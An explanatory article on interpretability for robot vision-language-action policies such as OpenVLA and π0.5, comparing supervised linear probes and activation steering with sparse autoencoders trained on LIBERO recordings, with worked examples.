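# Discovering features in robot policies without labels, using sparse autoencoders

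## How robot policies represent what they see and do

A robot policy is a rule that maps what a robot observes to what it does next. In traditional robotics, engineers build that rule from explicit models of the arm's geometry and motors, so they can inspect each part when something fails. Many newer policies are large neural networks that learn the rule from recorded demonstrations. Their intermediate results are long lists of numbers that nobody designed or can read directly. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. One of their tools, the sparse autoencoder, learns a dictionary of recurring patterns in the numbers without human labels. They developed it on language models and have applied it to robots mainly since 2025.

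Watching a robot reveals less about how its policy works than examining the network itself. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes a policy that puts the alphabet soup into a basket on command. When the researchers moved the basket five centimetres to the left, the arm put the soup on the floor. Policies of this kind complete more than 90% of their attempts on a standard simulated benchmark, but fail when an object shifts by a few centimetres. Video alone does not show whether the network had been using the instruction and the image of the basket, or replaying a movement tied to one spot on the table.

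### One time step

The policies discussed here are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Developers build them by further training a pretrained vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, on robot demonstrations until it outputs robot actions. For example, the instruction might be "put the bowl on the plate", a benchmark task listed in *Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2025), and the arm might be hovering above the bowl with its gripper open.

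The model cuts the camera image into small square patches, and an image encoder turns each patch into a vector. A tokenizer splits the instruction into words or pieces of words, and each piece also gets a vector. Each position in the resulting sequence is a token. Some models add the robot's own state, meaning its joint angles and gripper position. π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, rounds these readings to discrete values and enters them as text (Black, Brown and colleagues, *π0.5*, 2025). OpenVLA, an open-source model with seven billion parameters, doesn't use these readings. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) describes OpenVLA's whole input as one image and one instruction, with no memory of earlier frames.

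The sequence then passes through a stack of layers. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, write this as X(ℓ+1) = T(X(ℓ)), where X(ℓ) is a table with one row per token and one column per coordinate, and T is the next layer. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens, so the row for a patch showing the bowl can carry information about the word "bowl". Each row is called an activation, and in OpenVLA it has 4,096 numbers. With roughly 300 tokens, a single layer produces more than a million numbers each time the model computes an action.

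What an activation represents depends on its position in the sequence. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) describe information about the scene as mostly located at the image patches, information about the instruction at the words, and information about the coming movement at the positions from which the model produces its action. Buurmeijer and colleagues nonetheless average the activations from all positions into one vector per step, on the convenient assumption that this preserves most of the relevant information. Much of the later disagreement depends on whether it does.

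### Two ways of producing an action

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) divides current VLAs into models that turn actions into tokens for the language backbone to predict and models with a dedicated component that generates real-valued movement. OpenVLA is in the first group, and the version of π0.5 that people run on robots is in the second.

An OpenVLA action has seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing. In *OpenVLA*, Kim, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) took the range of each number in the training data, cut off the lowest and highest 1% as outliers, and divided the rest into 256 equal bins. Each bin needed a token in the vocabulary of the underlying language model, Llama 2. Its tokenizer has only 100 free slots, so the developers overwrote the 256 least-used tokens. To act, the model predicts seven tokens one after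 another, as it would predict words, and a lookup converts each bin back into a number. It runs about six times a second on a good consumer graphics card. Because the model chooses among discrete bins, an edit to its activations may have no effect on the action until the edit is large enough to change which bin is chosen.

π0.5 has two transformers side by side. The backbone, which processes images and text, has 18 layers and activations of 2,048 numbers. A smaller action expert, with activations of 1,024 numbers, generates the movement. The expert's tokens attend to the backbone's, and no backbone token attends to the expert, so information flows one way. In the original system the backbone first outputs a short subtask as text, such as "pick up the plate", and the expert then produces a chunk of 50 successive actions to carry it out.

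The expert does this by flow matching, which π0.5 takes over from its predecessor π0. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, set it out as follows. Take a recorded chunk of actions A and a random vector ε of the same size, and mix them in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

x(τ) = τA + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 this is pure noise and at τ = 1 it is the recorded movement. The velocity along the straight line between them is A − ε. Training consists of showing the network the mixture, together with the observation, and penalising the squared error in its prediction of that velocity. (The π0 paper prints the target with the opposite sign, ε − A, which does not fit its own rule for generating actions.) At run time there is no recorded chunk. The expert starts from fresh noise, predicts a velocity v, moves a tenth of the way and repeats:

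x(τ + 0.1) = x(τ) + 0.1 · v

After ten steps, the noise has become a smooth movement. The expert therefore produces ten sets of activations for every chunk, the first computed from noise, and a researcher has to choose which to read. The chunk length is configurable. Ahmed and colleagues report ten actions for the π0.5 version they ran on simulated tasks, while Grant and colleagues count 50 action positions in theirs.

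### Why a single coordinate is hard to read

A single coordinate of an activation rarely stands for a single quantity such as "gripper closing", so reading an activation one coordinate at a time mostly fails. The usual explanation is superposition, an idea from research on language models in which a network represents more quantities than a layer has coordinates, so each coordinate carries parts of many quantities.

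A toy case shows how that can work. Let an activation have two coordinates, and let three concepts share them, each with its own direction:

- gripper closing: (1, 0)
- bowl in hand: (−0.5, 0.87)
- arm moving down: (−0.5, −0.87)

All three concepts affect the first coordinate, so its value alone cannot identify any of them, but the activation's dot product with each concept's direction can. If only "gripper closing" is present, the activation is (1, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. If the gripper is closing and the bowl is in hand, the vectors add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the two concepts present still have positive values, though smaller ones. If all three are present, the vectors cancel to zero. The arrangement works only when few concepts are active at a time, which is why methods for undoing superposition use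 sparse descriptions.

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether individual coordinates correspond to concepts. A coordinate passed if the concept was true at least 90% of the time the coordinate was on, both in the recordings used to name it and in others. No coordinate in OpenVLA passed for any concept. Some did in the action experts of π0.5 and a third model, LingBot-VLA, mostly for directions of motion. That makes sense because an action expert is right next to the output. On a physical robot, 57 to 59% of the variance in the expert's activations at the last of the ten steps was a copy of the action. The OpenVLA result is consistent with superposition but doesn't prove it. A network with more coordinates than it needs could also spread a concept over many of them, because nothing in training rewards matching concepts to individual coordinates.

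The working assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, is that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. If v is a vector of length 1 in that direction and x is an activation, the dot product v · x measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a positive multiple of v to x should make the policy behave as if the concept were more strongly present. The assumption is weakest for quantities that vary continuously. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) argues that position, viewpoint and motion trace out curves and surfaces in activation space, which no single direction can capture.

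### Why robots are harder than language models

Researchers can interpret a direction from the middle of a language model by multiplying it by the matrix that produces the output and seeing which words it promotes. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, point out that this method does not work for VLAs, because their actions belong to a control space and don't correspond to words. Someone has to work out what the arm was doing before they can name a direction that shifts the third action number from bin 131 to bin 140.

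A partial exception is *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025), which projected activity within the layers of π0 and OpenVLA onto the token vocabulary. It found directions with readable meanings, such as speed, that influenced the choice of action. The backbones of both policies began as language models, and some of their original vocabulary apparently still describes their internal activity. But this method can name only directions that lie near a word.

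The other difficulty is judging an edit. A researcher can change an activation on a recorded frame and see that the predicted action differs, but not whether the difference matters. To find out, the researcher has to run the policy in closed loop, where each action changes the next image. One such attempt at a task is called a rollout. Small errors behave differently in rollouts than on recordings. Jin and colleagues describe rollouts of OpenVLA in which a disturbance pushed the output close to zero. The arm stopped, so the next image was the same as the last and the next action was also close to zero, with nothing in the observation to break the stall.

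Rollouts take substantial resources, and each usually returns one bit, success or failure. If a policy truly succeeds 90% of the time, fifty rollouts give a standard error of about four percentage points, so an edit that lowers success by five percentage points could easily go unnoticed. Grant and colleagues ran more than 420,000 rollouts across six models, which few groups have the resources to do. A success rate can also stay the same while the robot's motion changes, as Jin and colleagues also found.

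### LIBERO and DROID

Most of the closed-loop evidence comes from LIBERO (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a set of 130 simulated tasks for a robot arm. Its Spatial, Object and Goal suites have ten tasks each. Spatial varies where things are, Object varies which object the robot must move, and Goal varies what the robot must do with the objects. The remaining hundred tasks mix these demands, and ten of them are long. Interpretability papers typically use the three small suites and the ten long tasks, forty in all.

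Each task comes with 50 demonstrations. *Efficient Sensorimotor Learning for Open-world Robot Manipulation* (2025) reports that people produced them by steering the arm by remote control. *Libra-VLA* (2026) describes a training set of 1,693 episodes and 273,465 frames at ten frames a second, or about 16 seconds per episode. The dataset is small and its scenes repeat, so a pattern that looks like a general concept of grasping may reflect only one bowl in one place.

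DROID, by contrast, contains about 76,000 demonstrations, or some 350 hours, of people operating the same type of real arm in hundreds of different scenes. Its variety makes it hard to learn from. Kim and colleagues tried adding it to OpenVLA's training data at a weight of 10%, found that the model's accuracy on it stayed low, and dropped it for the final third of training. DROID also refers to the standard robot set-up used to record the demonstrations, so "on DROID hardware" means on a physical arm.

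### What a label is

Checking whether an activation represents a concept requires labels, which record when the concept is true, for instance "gripper closed" at frame 84. Some labels take far more work to produce than others.

The easiest labels to get are values the robot already logs because it needs them to run: joint angles, the position of the gripper, how far it is open, the commanded action and the instruction. Others can be computed from the log with simple arithmetic. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* uses the fraction of the episode that has passed, the distance to the place where the gripper first closes, and whether it has closed yet. Labels for upcoming actions, such as "gripper closing next", are also easy to get, since the log includes the next command.

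The log covers only the robot, so it records that the gripper closed but not what it closed on. This matters little in simulation, because the simulator tracks every object, and its data show whether the bowl is in the gripper or in the air, and therefore which phase the task has reached. On a physical robot, someone has to reconstruct this information. Ahmed and colleagues did so by combining the arm's motion and the hand's joint-sensor readings with object outlines from image-recognition models and a depth camera. They counted an object as carried only once its visible lower edge had risen five centimetres. A person checked the resulting labels on 30 demonstrations and found no errors, though this was with a fixed camera and two rehearsed tasks.

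People still have to assign other labels, such as the type of grasp (by the rim or by the side, for example) and the subtask. Buurmeijer and colleagues allow for grasp labels that an annotator assigns after watching the rollout, and they note that the early frames may show no sign of the eventual grasp. For π0.5, people described the steps of the multi-stage robot demonstrations.

These labels cover only concepts that somebody thought of in advance. For each label, a researcher can train a linear probe, a linear map that predicts the label from the activation. The alternative is to train a sparse autoencoder on the activations alone and then work out what its features mean. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* and found features in π0.5 that respond to grasping and carrying across the LIBERO recordings.

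## The case for choosing the concepts first: supervised linear probes

People who run a robot usually know what they want to know about its policy, such as how high the gripper is, whether it is about to close, or which object the arm is heading for. If labels exist for such a concept, researchers can score a probe's answers on episodes held out of its training. Buurmeijer and colleagues probe for the robot's states and actions, partly because these are directly measurable. A feature from a sparse autoencoder has no name at first, and researchers have nothing to score it against until somebody proposes one.

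The probe itself is simple:

ζ̂ = Wᵀx + b

Here x is the activation, W holds one weight per coordinate, b is a constant, and ζ̂ is the estimate of the concept ζ. Training chooses W and b so that the estimates match the labels. Researchers keep the probe this simple because a more flexible classifier can memorise its training labels, and then its accuracy reflects the classifier more than the network. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews a check for this from research on language models, in which experimenters also trained the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels. Linear probes tended to do much better on the real labels than on the random ones, while the gap was often small for nonlinear probes.

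### The first probes of OpenVLA

In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) wanted to connect OpenVLA to DIARC, a control system that reasons with true-or-false statements such as "the bowl is on the plate". They trained two probes on each of the model's 33 hidden states, one for statements about objects and one for statements about the action, such as whether the arm has grasped the bowl. The data came from five successful episodes of each of the ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks. Accuracy was above 90% at most layers but clearly lower at the first, before the backbone has processed the input. They had expected object statements to be readable in early layers and action statements in later ones, but found no such order.

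The 90% is less impressive than it sounds. Lu and colleagues dropped statements that were true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of frames, but they kept statements true in 5% of frames, for which a probe that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time. They also note that everything except two bowls starts in the same place in all ten tasks, and that the target is always the plate. The statements were therefore easy to predict, which Lu and colleagues think may have hidden a real difference between the two kinds of statement.

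Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, trained probes to predict a harder target. They averaged the image embeddings at each step into one vector, and the probes predicted how that vector would change over the next 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps. Probes given OpenVLA's internal activations did better than baseline probes trained on the embeddings alone, on every LIBERO suite and at every horizon. The probes given activations had an R², the share of variance explained, of 0.09 to 0.18 for one step and 0.52 to 0.67 for thirty. Small neural networks never did significantly better than linear probes, which supports the linear representation hypothesis, at least for this target.

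Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA has an implicit world model, an internal prediction of how its surroundings will change. A more modest explanation is that the activations carry information about the arm's next movement, which accounts for much of what changes in the picture. A probe could do well by decoding that movement, even if the network doesn't represent its consequences.

### Reading and steering with the same weights

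Neither group tried to change what the robot did. Buurmeijer and colleagues do, and they borrow two definitions from control theory. (Their "feature" is a concept chosen in advance, not an entry in a learned dictionary.)

- A concept ζ is *feature-observable* at layer ℓ if there is a map f that recovers it from the activation there, so that f(x) = ζ.
- A concept is *feature-controllable* at layer ℓ if there is a map g such that replacing x with g(x), and running the remaining layers as usual, brings ζ into a desired set of values.

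Neither property implies the other. The definitions allow any maps at all, and the paper's empirical claim is that linear ones are enough.

For f they use the linear probe above. The paper prints a cross-entropy loss for training it:

−Σ [ζ log(Wᵀx + b) + (1 − ζ) log(1 − (Wᵀx + b))]

This works for a yes-or-no label such as "gripper closed", provided that another function first maps the estimate to the range from 0 to 1. It does not work for a height in metres, so the text describes the probes for position and orientation as regressions on continuous labels.

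For g they add a vector u to the activation. Many vectors would move the probe's estimate into the desired range, and they choose the shortest, on the reasoning that a small edit is least likely to disturb everything else the activation represents:

minimise ‖u‖² subject to ζmin ≤ Wᵀ(x + u) + b ≤ ζmax

The solution takes one line. Any u has a part along W and a part at right angles to it. The second part makes u longer without changing the estimate, so the shortest solution lies along W. If the estimate is above the upper bound,

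u = (ζmax − ζ̂) W / ‖W‖²

and if it is below the lower bound, ζmin takes the place of ζmax. If the estimate is already within the bounds, u is zero and the policy runs untouched.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates and a probe for how high the arm has lifted an object has weights W = (0.3, 0.4). The probe estimates 0.14 m, and the operator wants at most 0.10 m. The estimate has to fall by 0.04, and ‖W‖² = 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, so

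u = −0.04 × (0.3, 0.4) / 0.25 = (−0.048, −0.064)

The edit changes the estimate by 0.3 × (−0.048) + 0.4 × (−0.064) = −0.04, which brings it to exactly 0.10 m. The edit has length 0.08. Changing only the second coordinate would also work, but would require an edit of length 0.1.

The edit guarantees only the probe's estimate at that layer. Only rollouts can show whether the robot then keeps the object below 10 cm, because that depends on what the later layers do with the edited activation.

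### What the probes read and what the edits did

Buurmeijer and colleagues trained probes at every layer of π0.5, on LIBERO, and of OpenVLA, on the BridgeData V2 robot dataset. For each quantity, they compared the best layer with a baseline that ignores the activation and always guesses the average for positions and orientations, or the more common answer for the gripper. They conclude that a linear map can extract both states and actions from the activations. For the robot's own position, a good score shows little more than that the network preserves information from its input, because the camera images show the arm and π0.5 can also receive the joint readings.

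They then pushed activations along the probe's direction by fixed amounts. In π0.5, the predicted action changed smoothly as the push grew. In OpenVLA, the gripper command responded in roughly the right order, but wrist rotation did not. The same push had less effect in later layers. They attribute this to activations growing longer with depth, which makes the push proportionally smaller.

The closed-loop tests used the ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks, with ten rollouts per task, and compared the controller against two baselines, no intervention and a written prompt. Buurmeijer and colleagues insist on reporting success rates alongside steering results, since an edit that keeps the gripper low but ruins the task is useless. Holding the gripper open or closed worked almost perfectly, with success above 90%. Constraining the arm's height for the first 15 steps also worked, with a modest drop in success.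 They could slow the arm down reliably but had more trouble speeding it up, and they suggest that the training data contain too few fast movements. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* reports the same difficulty with value-vector steering.

The three position changes in each action determine the robot's speed, which the policy does not output directly. The difficulty of speeding the robot up shows that it can miss a target even when the edit keeps the probe's estimate within bounds.

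Gripper state, height and speed all describe the robot's own body. Buurmeijer and colleagues leave more abstract concepts, such as relations between objects and the goal of a task, to future work. The method adds only a dot product and a vector addition to each edited layer, so the extra running time is negligible.

### Information that a policy has but does not use

Belinkov asks whether the model uses the information that a probe finds, which is a standing objection to all probing. A researcher trains the probe after the network has finished training, and nothing in the procedure connects the probe's output to the network's. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) restates the point for current models, noting that an activation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

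Belinkov describes experiments on language models with mixed results on whether a model uses the properties that probes can read. Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical properties from activations by training a linear probe, projecting out its direction, and repeating. The model predicted words about as well without some of the properties that probes had read easily, so those properties mattered little to its predictions. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe's gradients to adjust activations, which made their model better at matching verbs to subjects, so that probe had found something the model used.

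Defenders of probes reply with the second kind of experiment. If an edit along W changes the robot's behaviour in the predicted way, the later layers must respond to that direction. Buurmeijer and colleagues controlled the gripper and the arm's height this way, which is evidence that the later layers do respond. But each experiment is evidence only for the concept it steers, not for concepts that have been probed and never steered, and a test of at least one of those gave a negative result.

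Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, probed π0.5 for the fraction of an episode remaining. The model had been fine-tuned on VLABench, a simulated benchmark from which they used ten tasks with 500 recorded episodes each. A linear probe on the first layer of the backbone reached an R² of 0.95. They then changed the noun in the instruction, for example from "pear" to "apple", and kept the image the same. An arm halfway to the pear has made no progress on the apple task, so the probe's estimate should have changed. It hardly did, apparently because the probe had learned to judge progress only from the image.

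Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore distinguish *weak decodability*, where a linear probe works on data like its training data, from *strong decodability*, where the same probe also gives the right answer when someone changes the inputs the concept depends on. To get a probe that responded to the instruction, they added swapped instructions, labelled as zero progress, to its training set and moved the probe to the eleventh layer. Its R² on ordinary episodes fell to 0.33.

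Steering failed. When they shifted the first layer's activations by the equivalent of a fifth of the episode, probes on later layers reported the same progress as before, and the resulting actions did not resemble those that come later in the demonstration. They tested only one direction at one layer with one size of edit, on five demonstrations, so a different edit might still work. But another of their experiments suggests why it might not. When they changed the fruit named in the instruction and let the policy run, the arm went for the original fruit in all ten episodes. The backbone contained enough information for the retrained probe to tell the two instructions apart, but the policy did not use it.

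They also criticise Buurmeijer and colleagues' definitions on this ground. They argue that feature-controllability requires only that an edited value persist through the layers, so an edit could satisfy it without changing behaviour. They would require the edited policy to act as it would if the concept really had the new value. The criticism has less force when the concept is itself an action, since changing the action is changing the behaviour, but it applies fully to concepts about the scene.

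A probe can be useful even if the policy doesn't use the information the probe reads. Bhardwaj and colleagues used theirs to trigger an alarm when the estimated time remaining is well above what the elapsed time would predict. They tested it on rollouts with blurred, noisy, recoloured or partly covered images. They scored the alarm by the chance that it ranks a disturbed rollout above a normal one, so random guessing would score 0.5. On kinds of disturbance that the competing detectors had not trained on, it scored 0.96, against 0.89 for the better of two detectors trained on labelled failures. On unfamiliar tasks it came second, with 0.85 against 0.92.

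### When a readable direction is also a steering direction

Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, offer a theory of why reading and steering can come apart. In a language model, researchers usually look for one fixed direction per concept. A robot's choices depend on what a quantity will become after it acts, and the same action has different effects in different situations. Their probe therefore has weights that depend on the action:

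ψ(after a) = λ(x) · γ(a)

Here ψ is a physical quantity (such as a mug's height), λ(x) is the policy's representation of the state x, and γ(a) is a vector computed from the planned action sequence a.

Their toy example is a vehicle with sideways position p and heading θ, which drives at speed v and turns at rate ω. For small angles its sideways speed is θv, and its final sideways position is

p + θD + C

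where D is the total distance driven and C is the double integral of ω(s)v(t) over all pairs of times with s before t. If the vehicle turns and then drives, C is large. If it drives and then turns, C is zero. The whole expression is the dot product of (p, θ, 1), which depends only on the state, with (1, D, C), which depends only on the actions. Mathematicians call the full collection of such integrals the signature of the action sequence. Jeong and colleagues prove that for a broad class of physical systems, and for any finite list of quantities, some finite representation allows a probe of this form to predict all of them to any desired accuracy. That is an existence result. It leaves open whether training produces such a representation.

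A second theorem, on steering, assumes that the probe is exact and that the policy chooses actions with probability proportional to μ(a)exp(λ · S(a)), where S(a) is the signature and μ is a fixed starting distribution. Moving λ by an amount α along the right direction then multiplies the probability of each action sequence by exp(αψ), before rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The expected value of ψ changes with α at a rate equal to the variance of ψ, which is never negative, so steering harder never lowers the expected value of ψ. Real policies are not designed to have this form, and Jeong and colleagues present it as an abstraction.

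They tested the idea on OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA that produces eight actions at once through a small output network, using one LIBERO task with two mugs. From each of 404 recorded states, they ran 32 alternative action sequences and measured where the mugs ended up. The action-dependent probes predicted the mugs' displacement with an R² of 0.90 to 0.98. An ordinary probe of the current state predicted the mugs' heights after the actions with an R² of 0.64 and 0.62, and adding the action-dependent part raised this to 0.95 and 0.96.

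For steering, they combined the probe with the output network's derivatives to find the change in activation that would most increase the predicted quantity. The table gives the median difference in outcome between steering forwards and backwards by the same amount. A positive number means the quantity moved in the intended direction.

| Quantity to increase | Probe combined with output network | Ordinary probe direction |
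|---|---|---|
| Gripper height | +9.8 mm | −4.2 mm |
| White mug's height | +12.9 mm | −2.2 mm |
| Closeness of white mug to plate | +11.9 mm | −11.3 mm |
| Closeness of gripper to yellow-and-white mug | +9.3 mm | +2.9 mm |

In Jeong and colleagues' experiment, the combined direction worked at 138 of 140 states, while the ordinary direction had the wrong sign for four of the seven quantities they tried. This result may not apply to Buurmeijer and colleagues' controller, which also uses an ordinary probe direction, because its probes are for the robot's own actions. Jeong and colleagues' gripper-height probe reads the gripper's current height. If steering makes the policy represent the gripper as higher than it is, the policy may well respond by lowering it. That would explain the wrong signs, though nobody has tested this directly. The combined direction also has the advantage of editing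 the last layer, immediately before the output network, which comes close to editing the action itself.

In one held-out episode, after 2.4 seconds of closed-loop control, the gripper ended 9 cm from the white mug when steered towards it, 11.8 cm without steering, and 20 cm when steered away. Steering towards the other mug bent the path by a few centimetres, but the arm still went to the white mug first, as the task required. Jeong and colleagues call the experiments a proof of concept.

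### The price in labels

All of these methods need labels, which are harder to get for more interesting concepts. Jeong and colleagues had to run nearly 13,000 short action sequences in a simulator that could return to the same state each time, which a physical robot cannot do. Bhardwaj and colleagues had no true label for progress under a swapped instruction, so they used zero instead. Belinkov raises a subtler problem, which is that researchers probe for properties they already believe are relevant, and this can bias their conclusions about the network.

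Buurmeijer and colleagues list the need for labelled data as their first limitation. They note that large robot datasets may not have labels, and name sparse autoencoders as a possible way to find features without explicit ones. Molinari and colleagues had sketched a similar use for sparse autoencoders in 2025 but did not train one. Swann and colleagues, who did train them, cite the suggestion. Hugo Buurmeijer and Aiden Swann are co-authors on each other's papers.

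## The case for learning the features first: sparse autoencoders

A probe can't find a concept that nobody thought to label, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be trained on activations alone, without labels. Researchers run recorded episodes through the policy, save the activations, and train the SAE to reconstruct each activation vector from a few features in a dictionary that it learns at the same time. They can then look at the moments when each feature is strongest and perhaps find a concept they hadn't thought to look for.

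On their project's website, Swann and colleagues call linear probes an excellent choice where labels exist, and prefer SAEs for exploration. They had also tried principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, but couldn't match its components to the episode, task, subtask or progress made. SAEs are also practical because the analysis runs on recordings, so nobody has to operate a robot or a simulator to get a list of features.

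However, the eight layers of π0.5 that Swann and colleagues studied yield more than 12,000 features, and a feature is of little use until somebody works out what it means. A sparse autoencoder avoids the labelling that a probe requires beforehand, but its features still have to be named afterwards.

### Steps towards a dictionary

An early way to find features without labelling robot data was to take names from the policy's own vocabulary. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues studied the feed-forward network, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. Its output is a weighted sum:

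FFN(x) = f₁(x)w₁ + f₂(x)w₂ + … + fₘ(x)wₘ

The vectors wᵢ, called value vectors, are fixed once training ends, and only the weights fᵢ(x) depend on the input. A value vector has as many coordinates as the model's final activation, so researchers can convert it into a score for every token in the vocabulary and see which tokens score highest. For one value vector in PaliGemma, the vision-language model underneath π0, the top tokens include "mouse", "keyboard", "keys" and variants of those words.

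Häon and colleagues drew ten value vectors at random from each layer and checked whether at least four of each vector's top 30 tokens shared a pattern. They found such patterns about as often in π0 as in PaliGemma, even though robot training scores the model only on its actions. They then picked groups of 10 or 20 value vectors with related words and fixed their weights at a constant while OpenVLA ran in simulation. The simulated arm moved about 28% further per step, on average, with "fast" groups than with "slow" groups. On a physical arm, "slow" and "low" groups changed the output of a π0 variant, but "fast" and "high" groups made little difference. In the speed test on that arm, the researchers computed the steered actions but executed only the unsteered ones, so the test was not closed-loop.

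Häon and colleagues considered SAEs but decided against them. SAEs need a lot of data, their results depend on the dataset, and open robot datasets probably don't cover all the concepts that a policy retains from its vision-language training. Value vectors need no extra data, but each may mix several concepts, and vectors associated with similar words don't necessarily have similar effects. They give the example of a group of vectors that mixes "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

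Molinari and colleagues sketched an SAE that would let an operator check a robot's plans. It would split their probe's predicted change into features. If the arm was about to pick up a mug, for instance, a mug feature should weaken at the patches showing the table and strengthen at those showing the arm. The operator could then approve or veto the action. They did not build it because of the computation required, and their averaged embeddings could not have located the mug anyway.

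In *Controlling Vision–Language–Action Policies through Sparse Latent Directions*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, Khan, Boskov and colleagues steered a policy with SAE features, but their autoencoder had not been trained on robot data. Their policy follows Magma, a VLA whose text decoder is the language model LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. They took an autoencoder trained on layer 25 of the ordinary LLaMA model from the public library SAE Lens and inserted it at the same layer of the policy. Its features were therefore learned from a related network and may miss what the policy learned about moving an arm.

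To find a direction for opening the gripper, they collected pairs of similar inputs, one leading to "open" and the other to "close". They encoded both, subtracted one set of feature strengths from the other, and averaged the differences over all N pairs:

v = (1/N) Σ (z_open − z_close)

During a simulated task of putting a carrot on a plate, they added a multiple of v to the feature strengths, decoded the result and substituted it for the original activation. The gripper stayed open for longer. One feature, number 4909, had a dominant role, but amplifying it alone also changed the strength of many others.

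Khan and colleagues don't report a control run with the autoencoder inserted but no edit made, so reconstruction errors may account for part of the effect. They also used labels to choose the features, since each pair had a known action. Their experiment shows that SAE directions can move a gripper, but leaves open whether a dictionary learned from a policy contains anything a person can recognise. Swann and colleagues set out to test this.

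### How the autoencoder learns

Swann and colleagues use a TopK autoencoder, a design from language-model research that lets them set exactly how many features may be active. It handles one activation x as follows.

1. *Normalise.* Subtract a learned offset b, then subtract the average μ of the resulting coordinates from each of them, and divide by the length of what remains:

   x̃ = (x − b − μ) / ‖x − b − μ‖

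2. *Encode.* Multiply x̃ by a matrix W_enc with one row per feature, which gives every feature a score.

3. *Select.* Keep the k largest scores and set the others to zero. Set any negative score among the k to zero as well. The result is the list of feature strengths:

   z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc x̃))

4. *Decode.* Multiply each feature's direction, which always has length 1, by its strength, and add up the results. Then undo the normalisation to get the reconstruction x̂.

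Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to reduce this loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² / C + (1/32) · ‖e − ê‖² / C

The first term penalises the difference between the activation and its reconstruction, and the constant C puts this error on the scale of the activations' variance. This term corrects only the features in the top k, so the second term trains dead features, which Swann and colleagues define as those inactive for 500 training steps. Here e is the part of the normalised activation that the active features failed to reconstruct, and ê is a reconstruction of e from up to 512 dead features.

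A toy case shows the selection at work. Let the dictionary have three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), let k be 1, and let the activation be (1.2, 1.6). To keep the arithmetic short, skip the normalisation and score each feature by its dot product with the activation. The scores are 1.2, 1.6 and

0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.0

The third feature fits best, since 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) reproduces the activation exactly. Without it, the best single feature would give (0, 1.6), with a squared error of 1.44.

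With k = 2, the same scoring would also keep the second feature at 1.6, and the reconstruction would overshoot to (1.2, 3.2). The directions overlap, so plain dot products count part of the activation twice. The encoder therefore has its own weights, which training can adjust to correct for the overlap.

The toy case also shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the features the network uses. Suppose the first coordinate stands for "gripper closed" and the second for "arm rising", and the two usually occur together in the ratio 0.6 to 0.8. An autoencoder limited to one active feature could reconstruct most of these activations well by learning (0.6, 0.8) as a single combined feature, even if later layers of the policy treat the two quantities separately.

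### What people still decide

Sparse autoencoders are unsupervised only in that nobody supplies labels. People still choose the layer, the number of active features, the size of the dictionary and the data, and each choice affects which features come out. The design also assumes that an activation is a sum of a few fixed directions, so *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* treats any such method as a hypothesis about how the activations arise.

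The table gives the choices of Swann and colleagues. They picked roughly evenly spaced layers in each network.

| Part of the policy | Layers | Numbers per activation | Dictionary entries | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 backbone | 0, 5, 11, 17 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 100 |
| π0.5 action expert | 0, 5, 11, 17 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 64 |
| OpenVLA | 0, 8, 16, 24, 31 | 4,096 | 2,048 | 100 |

The dictionaries are surprisingly small. SAE researchers usually make the dictionary wider than the activation, to separate more quantities than the activation has coordinates. Here it is as wide as the activation in π0.5 and half as wide in OpenVLA, so it can't separate all the quantities that superposition would allow. Swann and colleagues tried wider dictionaries and found that many more features went dead, while the rest were about as interpretable. They attribute the success of small dictionaries to the small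 size of robot datasets. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, however, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) found that width and sparsity had the most influence on whether a feature responded to a single concept. They studied models such as CLIP, which matches images to captions. The two findings are compatible if the robot data contain too little variety to fill a wide dictionary.

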